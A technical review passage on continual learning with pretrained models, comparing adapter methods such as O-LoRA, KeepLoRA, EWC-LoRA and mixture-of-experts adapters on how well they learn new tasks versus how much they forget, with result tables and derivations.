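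Methods that reserve some capacity for new tasks can avoid much of the loss of plasticity. PackNet did so while it had free weights left. *Adversarial Continual Learning* (Ebrahimi, Meier et al., 2020) combines a shared module with a small private module for each task and reports negative intransigence, meaning that it learned new tasks better than the reference model did. If the reference is a jointly trained model, competition between tasks in that model may explain the result. Only a comparison with separate networks of the same total size would show that the earlier tasks had helped.

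## Experiments on pretrained models: orthogonal and penalised adapters

A fresh adapter for each new task is hard to outperform because pretraining already supplies many useful features. Most adapter studies report only final accuracy, but several publish enough detail to work out how well each method learned new tasks when it was first trained on them.

### Final accuracy against one adapter per task

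Liu and colleagues compared many methods on T5-large, an older language model, using two benchmarks. The short one has four text-classification tasks drawn from five datasets. Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on it. The long one has 15 tasks and adds logical inference and question answering. Each figure below is an average over three task orders.

| Final accuracy in percent | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
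|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter for each task, task known | 81.4 | 77.5 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.5 |
| Separate adapters chosen by a router | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| EWC | 50.3 | 45.1 |
| One adapter trained on every task in turn | 43.7 | 1.4 |

O-LoRA closes more than half of the gap between unprotected adapters and separate ones, but it still scores 5.6 points lower than separate adapters on the short benchmark and 7.9 points lower on the long one. Joint training also does slightly worse than separate adapters, so on average these tasks gain little from sharing parameters, even when all the data are available at once.

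The EWC row appears to come from training all the model's weights, so it probably doesn't show that a weight penalty is worse than no protection. Without protection, that kind of training ended at only 28.5 and 7.4 percent. EWC does much better when applied to a low-rank adapter. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, tested this combination with T5-large on the short benchmark and got 76.4 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for O-LoRA in their own runs.

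For the newer models they tested, Liu and colleagues report enough to calculate how much of O-LoRA's deficit comes from poor learning and how much from forgetting. On TRACE, a benchmark of eight mostly text-generation tasks, they give the final average score and the mean change in score on the first seven tasks after the model learned them. Subtracting seven eighths of that change from the final average gives the mean score just after the model learned each task.

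| Method | Llama 2 7B, final | Change on old tasks | Just after training | Qwen3.5-4B, final | Change on old tasks | Just after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters with a router | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| CLoRA | 45.3 | −6.0 | 50.6 | 60.8 | −4.0 | 64.3 |
| O-LoRA | 44.2 | −3.6 | 47.4 | 60.2 | −1.3 | 61.3 |
| N-LoRA | 44.0 | −1.6 | 45.4 | 58.4 | −1.4 | 59.6 |

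CLoRA restricts the directions of its updates but keeps training one shared adapter, while N-LoRA is designed to keep different tasks from changing the same parameters. CLoRA learned new tasks as well as separate adapters did, so its whole deficit against them comes from forgetting. O-LoRA learned new tasks less well. On Qwen3.5-4B (2026), it ended 4.0 points behind the separate adapters, with 2.9 points due to poorer learning and 1.1 to forgetting. On Llama 2 (2023), poorer learning and forgetting contributed about equally to its deficit. For N-LoRA, poorer learning accounts for more than three quarters of the deficit on both models.

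Among the three protected methods, those that forget less also learn less, but this may not reflect a real trade-off, because their similar final scores produce such a pattern by arithmetic alone. The comparison with separate adapters doesn't have this problem. It is also reasonably fair, because on these two models every method used the same learning rate and trained for one pass over each dataset. On a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, the separate adapters had a learning rate ten times that of the methods with a shared adapter, so differences between them are harder to interpret.

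O-LoRA's deficit does not seem to come from having too few trainable parameters. When Liu and colleagues raised its adapter rank from 8 to 10 on T5-large, accuracy changed from 76.5 to 76.4 percent on the short benchmark and from 70.2 to 70.4 percent on the long one.

In another experiment, they started each new adapter from what the model had learned on earlier tasks of the same family, instead of from zero. Average accuracy on the long benchmark rose by 2.3 points, and the gain appeared in all 18 runs. But more than 90 percent of the gain came from one dataset, CB, which tests logical inference and is so small that one pass over it takes a few training steps. Without CB and another tiny dataset, the gain was 0.08 points. On these benchmarks, then, knowledge from earlier tasks helps an adapter when it has very little data of its own, and otherwise makes almost no difference.

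### Removing the penalty from O-LoRA

Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that O-LoRA's constraint discards knowledge that related tasks could share. They tested this by training O-LoRA with rank-10 adapters on one order of the four text tasks, once with the usual orthogonality penalty and once without it. Removing the penalty raised average forward transfer to the next task from 43.70 to 49.45. In the same runs, the overlap with earlier adapters' directions was only about 5 percent without the penalty and 0.5 percent with it.

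Forward transfer in this test is accuracy on the next task *before* the model trains on it. The unpenalised model gave better answers on tasks it had not yet learned, but the test does not show that it went on to learn them better. The test is also small, with one random seed and only three transitions between tasks. An improvement of 17 points at a single transition would be enough to produce the whole average gain.

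Accuracy before training can be a poor predictor of accuracy afterwards. In *KeepLoRA*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on six tasks in sequence. The fourth was IconQA, a set of questions about simple diagrams, which came straight after a task of captioning photographs.

| Accuracy on IconQA, in percent | Just before training on it | Just after |
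|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 4.2 | 79.7 |
| O-LoRA | 0.0 | 75.9 |
| KeepLoRA | 10.1 | 76.9 |

Before training on IconQA, all three scored lower than the original LLaVA, which scored 19.2 percent. They had probably learned to answer in the form of a caption, which a little training on IconQA would correct. Of the three, KeepLoRA scored highest before training, but plain LoRA scored highest after it. The gain that Liu and colleagues found could similarly reflect better-formatted answers to the next task, and it might disappear once training begins.

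The overlapping part of the update is small, but it could still have caused the change. The percentages refer to squared size, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is by length, where it falls from about 22 percent of the update to about 7 percent. Even a small overlap can matter if the inputs lie mostly along the old directions, so the measurement doesn't rule out Liu and colleagues' explanation.

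The experiment doesn't confirm it either, because the penalty affects all of training, not only the final overlap. A useful control would penalise overlap with the same number of randomly chosen directions. If accuracy on the next task fell just as much, the drop would have little to do with knowledge from earlier tasks. Measuring accuracy after training, with and without the penalty, would show whether the constraint reduces learning or only the initial advantage.

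Even if the penalty reduces learning somewhat, it improved final accuracy on this benchmark. For the same task order, O-LoRA reached 75.4 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for adding new adapters without a penalty.

### When protection preserves the starting point

Luo and colleagues measured the harm to learning more directly. For each task, they compared a method's accuracy after training on that task alone with its accuracy just after learning the task in sequence. The difference is intransigence measured against a separate model trained with the same method.

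Their own method, KeepLoRA, protects two sets of input directions. The first, W_p, contains the main directions of the pretrained weights, which they found to carry most of the model's general knowledge. The second, M, contains the main directions of the features that earlier tasks used. Before training on a new task, the method computes the gradient G and removes the parts that lie in either set:

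Ĝ = G − W_p W_pᵀ G − M Mᵀ G

It then takes the r strongest directions of what is left, uses them as the adapter's input matrix A and freezes them, so that training changes only B. Inputs along the protected directions therefore have no effect on the new adapter's output. Within the remaining space, the adapter starts with the directions in which the new task's gradient is largest, whereas O-LoRA starts with random directions and uses a penalty to push them away from the old ones.

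The tests used CLIP on a sequence of 11 image datasets. KeepLoRA and plain LoRA did about equally well when trained on single tasks. Both scored lower when trained on the tasks in sequence, but KeepLoRA's scores dropped less, whether the adapters had 0.49 million or 0.98 million trainable parameters. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KeepLoRA++*, found the same for an extended version of the method.

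Protection can therefore improve new learning, probably because it keeps earlier training from damaging the model that later tasks start from. On datasets not yet used in training, KeepLoRA averaged 69.0 percent, close to the original CLIP's 69.4 percent, while plain LoRA averaged only 58.3 percent. Similarly, Dragomir and colleagues found that an unprotected T5 adapter learned later tasks much worse than one with a penalty.

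The comparison doesn't show how much of KeepLoRA's advantage comes from protecting old directions, because the method also freezes the input matrix and chooses it from the gradient. Luo and colleagues added these parts one at a time. Freezing a random input matrix raised final accuracy from 59.4 to 69.5 percent, choosing the matrix from the gradient raised it to 75.4, and protecting the directions of earlier tasks raised it to 86.1. Also protecting the pretrained weights left final accuracy unchanged but slightly improved accuracy on tasks still to come. Luo and colleagues don't report accuracy just after each task for the intermediate versions.

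KeepLoRA also impairs learning, as can be seen by comparing results for the same task at different points in the sequence. Luo and colleagues trained it on the 11 datasets in two orders and published its accuracy after every step. The first task in each order has no earlier tasks to protect, so its score serves as a baseline for training a separate model on that task.

| Accuracy just after training, in percent | As first task | Later in the sequence |
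|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 59.0 | 51.6 (seventh) |
| Car models | 86.2 | 84.3 (tenth) |

The other nine datasets never came first, and their accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +0.9 points from the earlier of the two positions to the later one. Over all 11 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point, which is a small drop, but the drop for aircraft was large.

Just before training on aircraft, its seventh task, KeepLoRA scored 24.0 percent on that dataset, about the same as the original CLIP's 24.8 percent, so a damaged starting point probably doesn't explain the aircraft result. It seems more likely that the protected directions included some needed to tell similar aircraft apart. A variant that also learns a reference vector for each class, outside the constrained weights, lost only 1.4 points on aircraft and 0.7 on cars. This fits that explanation, although each comparison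 rests on only two training sequences.

### Learning cost on image questions

In one benchmark with complete accuracy tables, LLaVA learned five specialist subjects in turn: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. The mean score just after training on each subject was 65.7 percent for plain LoRA, 65.7 for O-LoRA and 66.5 for KeepLoRA. The final averages were 54.5, 56.1 and 64.4 percent respectively, so O-LoRA and KeepLoRA reduced forgetting here with no apparent loss of learning.

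The second benchmark, the one that includes IconQA, gave a different result.

| Score just after training | Plain LoRA | O-LoRA | KeepLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Artistic images (ImageNet-R) | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| 2. Scientific figures (ArxivQA) | 92.1 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| 3. Captions (VizWiz) | 61.0 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| 4. Diagrams (IconQA) | 79.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| 5. Visual arithmetic (CLEVR-Math) | 77.9 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
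| 6. Captions (Flickr30k) | 58.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Final average | 61.4 | 64.1 | 67.8 |

On the first three tasks, the protected methods learned about as well as plain LoRA or slightly better. On the last three, O-LoRA trailed plain LoRA by 3.4 points on average and KeepLoRA by 3.0. This is consistent with protection leaving less room for learning as tasks accumulate, but arithmetic and diagrams may also need larger changes to the model than captions do, wherever they come in the sequence. Training in the reverse order would help separate the two explanations.

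Both methods still outperformed plain LoRA overall. KeepLoRA's initial learning was 1.0 point lower on average, but it finished 6.5 points ahead. O-LoRA's was 1.6 points lower, and it finished 2.7 points ahead. These comparisons don't show how far any of the three methods fell short of separate adapters.

### A large learning cost on video tasks

The final accuracy on the last task is also its immediate accuracy, because no training follows it. Readers can therefore check for poor learning in studies that publish final scores for every task but no full accuracy table.

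The check reveals a large failure in the video experiments in *KeepLoRA++*. These experiments use a video question-answering benchmark from *CL-VISTA* (2026), with eight tasks ranging from counting objects to reasoning about situations. For the seventh task, *KeepLoRA++* also reports the average of the scores after the seventh and eighth rounds of training, from which one can calculate the score just after learning.

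| Score in percent | Sports (7th), just after training | Reasoning (8th), just after training | Final average, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 89.8 | 86.9 | 68.6 |
| O-LoRA | 67.4 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
| RegLoRA | 86.2 | 86.5 | 54.0 |
| KeepLoRA++ | 89.7 | 86.8 | 75.3 |

O-LoRA trailed plain LoRA by 22 points on the seventh task and by 40 on the eighth. After training on the reasoning task, O-LoRA scored 47.0 percent on it, below the 52.7 percent that plain LoRA averaged before training on it. O-LoRA also finished 15 points behind plain LoRA overall, so protecting earlier tasks did more harm than good here.

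RegLoRA, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, had the opposite problem. It learned the last two tasks nearly as well as plain LoRA, but its score on the sports task then fell from 86.2 to 52.9 after one more task. The two methods had almost the same final average, so the average alone does not show which of them had trouble learning.

The number of tasks alone probably does not explain O-LoRA's failure, since it reached 81.3 percent on the last dataset in a sequence of 11 image datasets, close to KeepLoRA's 82.0. A more plausible cause is that the penalty was too strong. O-LoRA sums its penalty over all earlier adapters, so the penalty can grow along the sequence if its weight stays fixed, and a weight that works for one model and set of tasks may be far too strong for another. Luo and colleagues tuned O-LoRA carefully for the image datasets. Sweeping the penalty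 weight on the video tasks would show whether the failure comes from orthogonality itself or from a poor setting.

KeepLoRA++ also constrains directions but learned both of the last tasks as well as plain LoRA. It differs from KeepLoRA mainly in making smaller updates in the early layers of the network and larger ones in the later layers. Luo and colleagues derive this rule from a simple optimisation problem. Suppose that an update of a given size in layer l harms old knowledge in proportion to κ_l. Let g_l be the size of the new task's gradient in the directions that the method allows, and c_l the step taken along it. The method should minimise the harm

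½ Σ_l κ_l c_l² g_l²

while keeping the expected progress on the new task, Σ_l c_l g_l², fixed. The solution is a step c_l proportional to 1/κ_l. If old knowledge is four times as sensitive to changes in an early layer as in a late one, the step in the late layer should be four times as large. In this calculation, moving the updates to less sensitive layers reduces forgetting without slowing new learning. But it describes only a small step, and the schedule they use is a straight line from early to late layers, not a measurement of κ_l.

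The scaling added 0.5 points to final accuracy on the 11 image datasets and between 1 and 1.5 points on the two image-question benchmarks. *CL-VISTA* tested ten other methods on two video models and found none that was best on all its measures. Those that learned the new tasks well tended either to lose general ability or to need a lot of extra computation or memory.

### A weight penalty on one shared adapter

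Weight penalties are less common than orthogonality constraints in work on adapters, partly because EWC is expensive for large models. It needs a copy of the old weights and an importance score for every one of them. Zheng and colleagues reduce the cost by training a single adapter and merging it into the model after each task. If AB is the adapter's update, their method, EWC-LoRA, minimises

L_t(A, B) + (λ/2) Σ_j F_j · (AB)_j²

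where the sum runs over every entry of the full weight matrix and F_j adds up the Fisher information from all earlier tasks. The penalty is centred on the latest merged weights instead of keeping a separate anchor for each old task. Its stiffness still accumulates, so the one-weight calculation predicts slower learning later in the sequence.

The experiments used image classification with a pretrained vision transformer, which had to choose among all the classes seen so far. Plasticity in the table is the accuracy on each task just after learning it, divided by the accuracy of a model trained only on that task, averaged over tasks. Stability is the fraction of a task's best accuracy that remains at the end of the sequence. InfLoRA confines each new adapter to directions that earlier tasks did not use. SD-LoRA keeps the directions of old adapters but lets later tasks rescale them.

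| Dataset and method | Plasticity, % | Stability, % | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain LoRA | 98.9 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-100, InfLoRA | 95.8 | 94.8 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SD-LoRA | 98.2 | 91.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100, EWC-LoRA | 98.0 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
| DomainNet, plain LoRA | 97.9 | 81.3 | 69.8 |
| DomainNet, InfLoRA | 97.3 | 83.8 | 71.0 |
| DomainNet, SD-LoRA | 98.7 | 82.5 | 71.3 |
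| DomainNet, EWC-LoRA | 93.8 | 91.5 | 73.5 |
| ImageNet-R, plain LoRA | 99.6 | 78.6 | 64.9 |
| ImageNet-R, InfLoRA | 97.3 | 92.7 | 74.4 |
| ImageNet-R, SD-LoRA | 95.6 | 91.8 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-R, EWC-LoRA | 93.2 | 95.6 | 72.9 |

Plain LoRA learned almost as well as separate models, so training in sequence did little harm to learning by itself. Most of the other methods' shortfall must therefore come from their protection against forgetting. Compared with plain LoRA, EWC-LoRA's plasticity was 0.9 points lower on CIFAR-100, 4.1 lower on DomainNet and 6.3 lower on ImageNet-R. Its stability was 6.9, 10.2 and 17.0 points higher, respectively, and its final accuracy was higher on all three.

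On ImageNet-R, EWC-LoRA forgot less than any other method but finished 1.5 points behind InfLoRA, which forgot more but learned better. This shows that protection against forgetting can go too far. EWC-LoRA still beat plain LoRA, which has no such protection, by 8 points, so a comparison with an unprotected learner alone would not have revealed the problem.

Some of the apparent loss of plasticity may be confusion between tasks, because the models had no task labels. A model without protection tends to assign images to the classes it learned most recently, which raises its score on the newest task. A protected model sometimes mistakes a new image for an old class.

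The plasticity scores for a fourth dataset, ImageNet-A, are weak evidence until someone explains why they don't fit the final accuracies. They are 72.7 percent for InfLoRA and 92.8 for EWC-LoRA, which would be the largest loss of plasticity on any of the four datasets. Multiplying plasticity by stability gives a rough estimate of the share of separate-model accuracy that remains at the end, so dividing the final accuracy by this product should give about the same separate-model accuracy for every method. On the other three datasets, these estimates differ between methods by no more than about two points, but on ImageNet-A they range from 48 percent for plain LoRA to 79 percent for InfLoRA.

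### Choosing what to penalise, and how strongly

Zheng and colleagues also varied the penalty strength λ from 10 to 10 billion. A weak penalty left plasticity high and stability low, and a strong one did the reverse. This is better evidence that protection reduces learning than a comparison between methods, because the data, the model and the method stayed the same. EWC-LoRA's scores in the table therefore depend on the choice of λ, which was 10 million for all four datasets. That value gave good results on CIFAR-100 and DomainNet but was probably too strong for ImageNet-R.

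The best λ is specific to this set-up because it depends on how the Fisher information is estimated. With a more exact estimate, from 500 images, the best λ on CIFAR-100 was 100,000, a hundred times smaller than with the less exact estimate, and final accuracy was slightly higher at 88.3 percent. A study that copies λ from earlier work but estimates importance differently may therefore apply a penalty that is far too strong or too weak.

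The estimate of importance affects the cost as well. Zheng and colleagues compared three versions of the penalty on CIFAR-100.

| Source of the importance scores | Plasticity, % | Stability, % | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 98.9 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| Computed once, before training | 94.7 | 93.2 | 83.9 |
| Computed separately for matrices A and B | 96.5 | 94.2 | 86.4 |
| Computed for the full update AB | 98.0 | 94.5 | 87.9 |

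The version that computes importance once, before training, reduced learning the most and raised final accuracy by less than a point. Its scores are based on the original model and reflect little of what the adapter has learned since. The second version penalises changes to A and B separately, although the model's behaviour depends only on their product. A change in A can cancel a change in B and leave the product unchanged, but this version would still penalise both. The third version avoids this by computing importance for the product. It preserved performance on old tasks slightly better than the other two and allowed the most new learning.

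Some of the loss in learning is therefore avoidable, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues also found in small networks. The improved version needs about 6 gigabytes of extra memory during training, compared with 4 for separate scores and 1 for scores computed in advance.

When Zheng and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 and 20 tasks, EWC-LoRA's lead over plain LoRA grew with the number of tasks. EWC-LoRA's final accuracy fell from 90.0 to 87.9 to 85.5 percent, while plain LoRA's fell from 87.2 to 83.0 to 74.8. Longer sequences did not expose the weakness that EWC showed in networks trained from random weights. Pretraining may explain part of the difference from Continual World, because a model that needs only small changes for each task can tolerate a stiffer penalty. But these are final accuracies, so the lead could grow simply because plain LoRA forgets more, even if EWC-LoRA learns the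 twentieth task much worse than the first. Ning and colleagues applied EWC to much larger language models and found no setting that gave both good learning and little forgetting, so the good results with image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

### Do related tasks lose the most?

Results for immediate accuracy support the claim that protecting a pretrained model can reduce new learning. O-LoRA learned worse than separate adapters on TRACE and worse than plain LoRA on the later image questions and the video tasks. EWC-LoRA lost plasticity as its penalty grew stronger. The drop in accuracy was usually a few points, with the video tasks as the main exception. However, some methods, such as KeepLoRA, can learn tasks in sequence better than plain LoRA.

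The more specific claim by Liu and colleagues, that orthogonality does the most harm when tasks are related, has much weaker support. It rests on the geometric argument about overlapping updates and on accuracy before training. KeepLoRA's results hint that the claim is right. Its largest loss was on aircraft models after it had learned car models, and the next largest was on cars after it had learned aircraft. Both tasks involve telling similar vehicles apart, so they may well need some of the same directions. But these were also the only two datasets with a score from the start of a sequence, where no earlier task restricts learning, so the comparison could hardly have revealed such a large loss on any other dataset.

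A direct test would be to train adapters on pairs of related and unrelated tasks, with and without the constraint, and compare their accuracy on the second task with that of a fresh adapter, using both small and large datasets. If earlier tasks help only when data are scarce, as they did on the long text benchmark, a constraint that blocks this help should reduce accuracy most on small datasets and very little on large ones, however closely the tasks are related.

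## Experiments on shared mixture-of-experts adapters

A mixture-of-experts adapter could separate tasks by sending them to different experts. When tasks share experts, some weights still serve several tasks, and the router determines which weights are shared.

### One training step

Suppose a layer has four LoRA experts, two of which are active at a time. For an input x from a new task, the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The layer keeps experts 1 and 2, and a softmax turns their scores into weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The output is

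y = Wx + 0.67 · B_1 A_1 x + 0.33 · B_2 A_2 x

If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and g_e is the weight of expert e, the gradient for that expert's output matrix is

∂L/∂B_e = g_e · δ (A_e x)ᵀ

This step changes experts 1 and 2 but not the other two. If an old task also relies on expert 1, the step changes that task's outputs too, even though it used none of that task's data.

The router learns at the same time. Writing E_e(x) for B_e A_e x, the gradient for the score of an active expert is

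∂L/∂s_e = g_e · [δ · E_e(x) − Σ_j g_j δ · E_j(x)]

An expert's score rises if its output reduces the loss more than the weighted average of the active experts does. When old tasks use the same router, this change can send their inputs to different experts. An old task can therefore lose accuracy because its experts have changed or because its inputs no longer reach them.

Sharing a pool of experts can also impair learning on new tasks. Freezing experts protects old tasks, but if two of ten experts are frozen after each task, none are left to train on the sixth. The router may also keep choosing the same experts, so a new task uses only part of the available capacity. If there are fewer experts than kinds of task, some experts must use the same weights for tasks that need different ones.

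### When the router favours a few experts

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ReMix*, measured how many experts really contribute to an output. For router weights π_i, the effective number is

(Σ π_i)² / Σ π_i²

Weights of 0.67 and 0.33 give 1.8 effective experts, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.02. In an existing mixture of LoRA adapters that they trained on school mathematics problems, the effective number in the last layer fell from about 4 to 1 within 1,000 steps and did not recover, judging by the most uneven weights at each step. Both gradients above are proportional to g_e, so an expert with a tiny weight hardly learns and has little chance of regaining inputs.

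Different inputs can still have different dominant experts, so the mixture as a whole may use all its experts. The experiment shows that a mixture can have less capacity for each input than its size suggests. It used only one dataset, so it does not show whether this gets worse over a sequence of tasks.

The usual remedy is an extra loss that rewards even use of the experts. Liu, Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *CP-MoE*, object that in continual learning this loss can send new inputs to unsuitable old experts just to balance the load. But their own method still needs it, and its final average on eight language tasks fell from 50.8 to 46.0 when the loss was removed.

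Spreading inputs evenly across experts does not keep tasks separate. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Monarch-MoE*, examined a mixture with four experts per layer after each of five tasks. Each expert position received between 23 and 27 percent of the selections. These shares are averages over 224 routers, so they could hide specialisation within single layers. But on every task, the routers sent test inputs to at least 99 percent of the individual experts, which suggests that later training could overwrite almost any of them.

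### How many experts a sequence needs

In *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear model with M experts. In each round, one of N tasks arrives at random with s examples, and the router sends them all to a single expert. Each expert is a vector of d weights. Because d is larger than s, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and training moves the expert to the setting nearest its current weights.

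This rule implies that a used expert can learn a new task either better or worse than a fresh one. If the inputs point in random directions, training removes on average a share s/d of the squared distance between the expert's weights w and the task's true weights w*. The expected error just after training is then

(1 − s/d) · ‖w − w*‖²

With d = 100, s = 60 and true weights of length 1, a fresh expert starts at zero and ends with an error of 0.4. An expert that starts with an equally long but perpendicular solution to an old task ends with an error of 0.8, while one that starts at a squared distance of 0.2 from the true weights ends with an error of 0.08. These differences shrink as s approaches d, so in this model sharing matters most when data are scarce.

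A single expert that serves every task has a long-run error close to the average squared distance between tasks. The error is much lower when the number of experts, M, exceeds the number of tasks, N, and is at least of the order of N ln N. Experts specialise partly by chance, so with fewer of them some task might not get one. After a period of exploration, each expert specialises in one task and stops changing. Forgetting then stops building up, so its average over all rounds shrinks towards zero.

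When there are fewer experts than tasks, the theory assumes that the tasks form K clusters of similar tasks and that the number of experts, M, is at least of the order of K ln K. Each expert comes to specialise in one cluster but keeps shifting between the tasks in it, which leaves an error that depends on how far apart those tasks are. Adding experts cannot remove this error, because the router cannot distinguish between tasks in the same cluster.

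Once every task or cluster has an expert, adding more experts only prolongs exploration. Exploration lasts about M/η rounds, where M is the number of experts and η is the router's learning rate, so doubling the number of experts doubles the time they spend training on mismatched tasks. In simulations with six tasks in three clusters, 20 experts took longer to converge than 10 and performed no better.

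The router also has to stop learning. If it continues, the balancing loss evens out the scores until their differences are smaller than the random noise that encourages exploration, and the router starts to choose the wrong experts. Li and colleagues therefore freeze it once its scores have settled. This is safe in their model because the same N tasks keep returning, but a frozen router could not learn where to send a new kind of task. The theory also does not cover the hardest case, in which there are several experts but even more clusters.

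### Immediate and final accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts adapters on the two LLaVA benchmarks from the previous section: MLLM-DCL, which covers five specialist subjects, and UCIT, which has six tasks that are more varied. LoRA-MoE and MoELoRA are plain mixtures of LoRA experts, while CL-MoE adds a second router for whole tasks and gradually blends new updates into old experts.

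| Method | MLLM-DCL, just after training | MLLM-DCL, final | Adapter size, millions | UCIT, just after training | UCIT, final | Adapter size, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared LoRA adapter | 65.0 | 53.0 | 80 | 76.9 | 61.2 | 40 |
| MoELoRA | 64.9 | 54.8 | 93 | 71.2 | 59.0 | 52 |
| LoRA-MoE | 67.5 | 48.0 | 164 | 69.5 | 46.1 | 247 |
| CL-MoE | 66.1 | 54.9 | 405 | 71.5 | 58.5 | 247 |
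| Monarch-MoE | 63.8 | 51.2 | 164 | 69.3 | 53.2 | 127 |

The main failure is forgetting. After learning each benchmark's tasks, LoRA-MoE had lost 19 points on MLLM-DCL and 23 on UCIT, while CL-MoE had lost 11 and 13 respectively.

CL-MoE was more than twice as large as LoRA-MoE on MLLM-DCL, but size probably does not explain its better final score. Enlarging LoRA-MoE almost tenfold, to 1.6 billion parameters, raised its immediate score to 69.2 but left its final score at 47.3. On UCIT, where the two were about the same size, CL-MoE's final score was 12 points higher. The scores for CL-MoE, MoELoRA and the single adapter come from a published benchmark library, so other training details may differ.

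MLLM-DCL has no published scores for separately trained models, so the amount of learning the mixtures lost cannot be measured there. LoRA-MoE did learn each of the five subjects 1 to 5 points better than the single shared adapter. For UCIT, the nearest reference is *CoRe-MoE* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a new set of full LoRA experts on each task, kept the sets separate and reached an average of 73.2. Just after training, LoRA-MoE scored 3.7 points below that average and CL-MoE 1.7 points below, and both lost much more by forgetting. Even against the single adapter's 76.9, poor learning accounts for less than a third of either mixture's final deficit.

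Sharing probably did not cause the mixtures' weaker learning on UCIT, since a single adapter shares all its weights between tasks and learned better than any of the mixtures. The mixtures' settings may matter more. In the *CoRe-MoE* experiments, a much larger version of MoELoRA averaged about 75.3 just after training, slightly above the single adapter's 74.8.

Monarch-MoE's built-in protection against forgetting more clearly reduces its ability to learn new tasks. It divides each expert's matrices into blocks, so that a change to one pair of blocks affects only one slice of the layer's output. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of blocks per side from one to eight while holding the parameter count and the scale of the updates fixed. Forgetting of the first task fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points, but immediate accuracy on the second also fell, from 52.9 to 50.5. They ran each setting only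 once. On MLLM-DCL, Monarch-MoE learned 3.7 points less than LoRA-MoE, but this larger gap is harder to interpret because the scaling factor on Monarch-MoE's updates was 32 times smaller.

DISCO is a method that keeps tasks in separate subspaces and activates the relevant ones. Adding the same block structure to it almost eliminated forgetting on UCIT, but lowered immediate accuracy from 75.9 to 68.6 and final accuracy from 69.7 to 67.6. Varying the scale of the updates by a factor of more than two hardly changed this result.

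### Between isolated and merged experts

*CP-MoE* is a compromise between giving each task its own frozen expert, which keeps tasks from building on one another, and letting all tasks overwrite the same experts. Before changing any permanent expert, the system trains a temporary one on a small sample of the new task, such as 10,000 tokens of text. It compares the temporary expert's activations with those of each permanent expert, and the router then favours the most similar ones. The temporary expert's training also produces scores for how important each weight is to the task. The system then discards the temporary expert and trains the permanent ones. Once they have learned the task, it adds the importance scores to a penalty on later changes, counting them more heavily for similar experts.

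In an ablation with five random seeds, the penalty cut forgetting on eight language tasks from 2.3 to 0.8 points and raised the final average from 48.5 to 50.4. Adding the forgetting back to these averages shows that, before any forgetting, the model with the penalty had learned the tasks about as well as the one without it, or slightly better. CP-MoE also finished 1.5 points ahead of CL-MoE on ten kinds of visual question, almost entirely because it forgot less.

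Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAM*, rewrote one set of questions about scientific figures to call for different answer formats, such as a letter, a short text, or yes or no. A model trained on one format often gave the right content in the wrong form when tested on another. CRAM therefore shares experts only among tasks whose instructions have a similar form.

Within a group, CRAM gives a new expert only those directions that existing experts hardly cover, and adds an orthogonality penalty. If the columns of Q span the input directions of the old experts, and h is an input to the layer, the penalty is the average of

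(1 − ω_new) · ‖ΔW_new Q Qᵀ h‖²

where ω_new is the new expert's share of the routing weight. The penalty is strong for inputs that depend mainly on old experts and weak for those that depend on the new one. O-LoRA's penalty ignores the inputs altogether.

A plain mixture reached a final accuracy of 53.3 percent on UCIT. Grouping by instructions raised this to 66.4 percent, and choosing the rank of each expert to fit the task raised it to 68.9 percent. Tang and colleagues then added a new routing rule and the orthogonality penalty in one step, which raised accuracy to 74.7 percent but did not show how much the penalty contributed. Any loss of learning was small on Flickr30k, the last task in the usual order, where CRAM scored 57.4 and an ordinary shared mixture scored 58.3.

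CoRe-MoE does the reverse of an orthogonal method and makes later tasks reuse old directions. It trains three experts of rank 8 on the first task, which gives 24 input directions V and 24 output directions U in each layer. It then freezes both sets. Each expert for a later task has the form

ΔW = U C Vᵀ

where only the 24 by 24 matrix C is trainable. A later task needs about 0.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 60 million for full experts. The final average on UCIT was 71.2, or 2.0 points below full experts, with almost no forgetting.

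CoRe-MoE fell behind the single shared adapter mostly on two tasks. It scored 65.7 percent on diagrams and 66.4 on visual arithmetic, while the shared adapter had scored 75.5 and 72.7 just after learning them. On the other four tasks, the gap was at most 2.5 points. O-LoRA and KeepLoRA also fell furthest behind on diagrams and arithmetic, even though they keep updates for new tasks out of the directions used for old ones. These two tasks probably need larger or more specific changes than captions do, so any tight restriction on those changes lowers their scores.

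With a full-size router, the directions learned from the first task may be little better than random ones. Liu and colleagues got 71.5 with the learned directions and 71.1 with random ones. With the small router that CoRe-MoE normally uses, random directions lowered the score from 71.2 to 67.0, perhaps because that router receives the inputs only through V.

### Adding experts to make room for new tasks

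Experts can also increase plasticity. *DIMoE-Adapters* adds an expert during training when a frequently used one has unusually unstable gradients, on the assumption that the task needs more capacity. The new expert starts as a slightly altered copy of the unstable one. The method also removes experts that receive few inputs and have small gradients.

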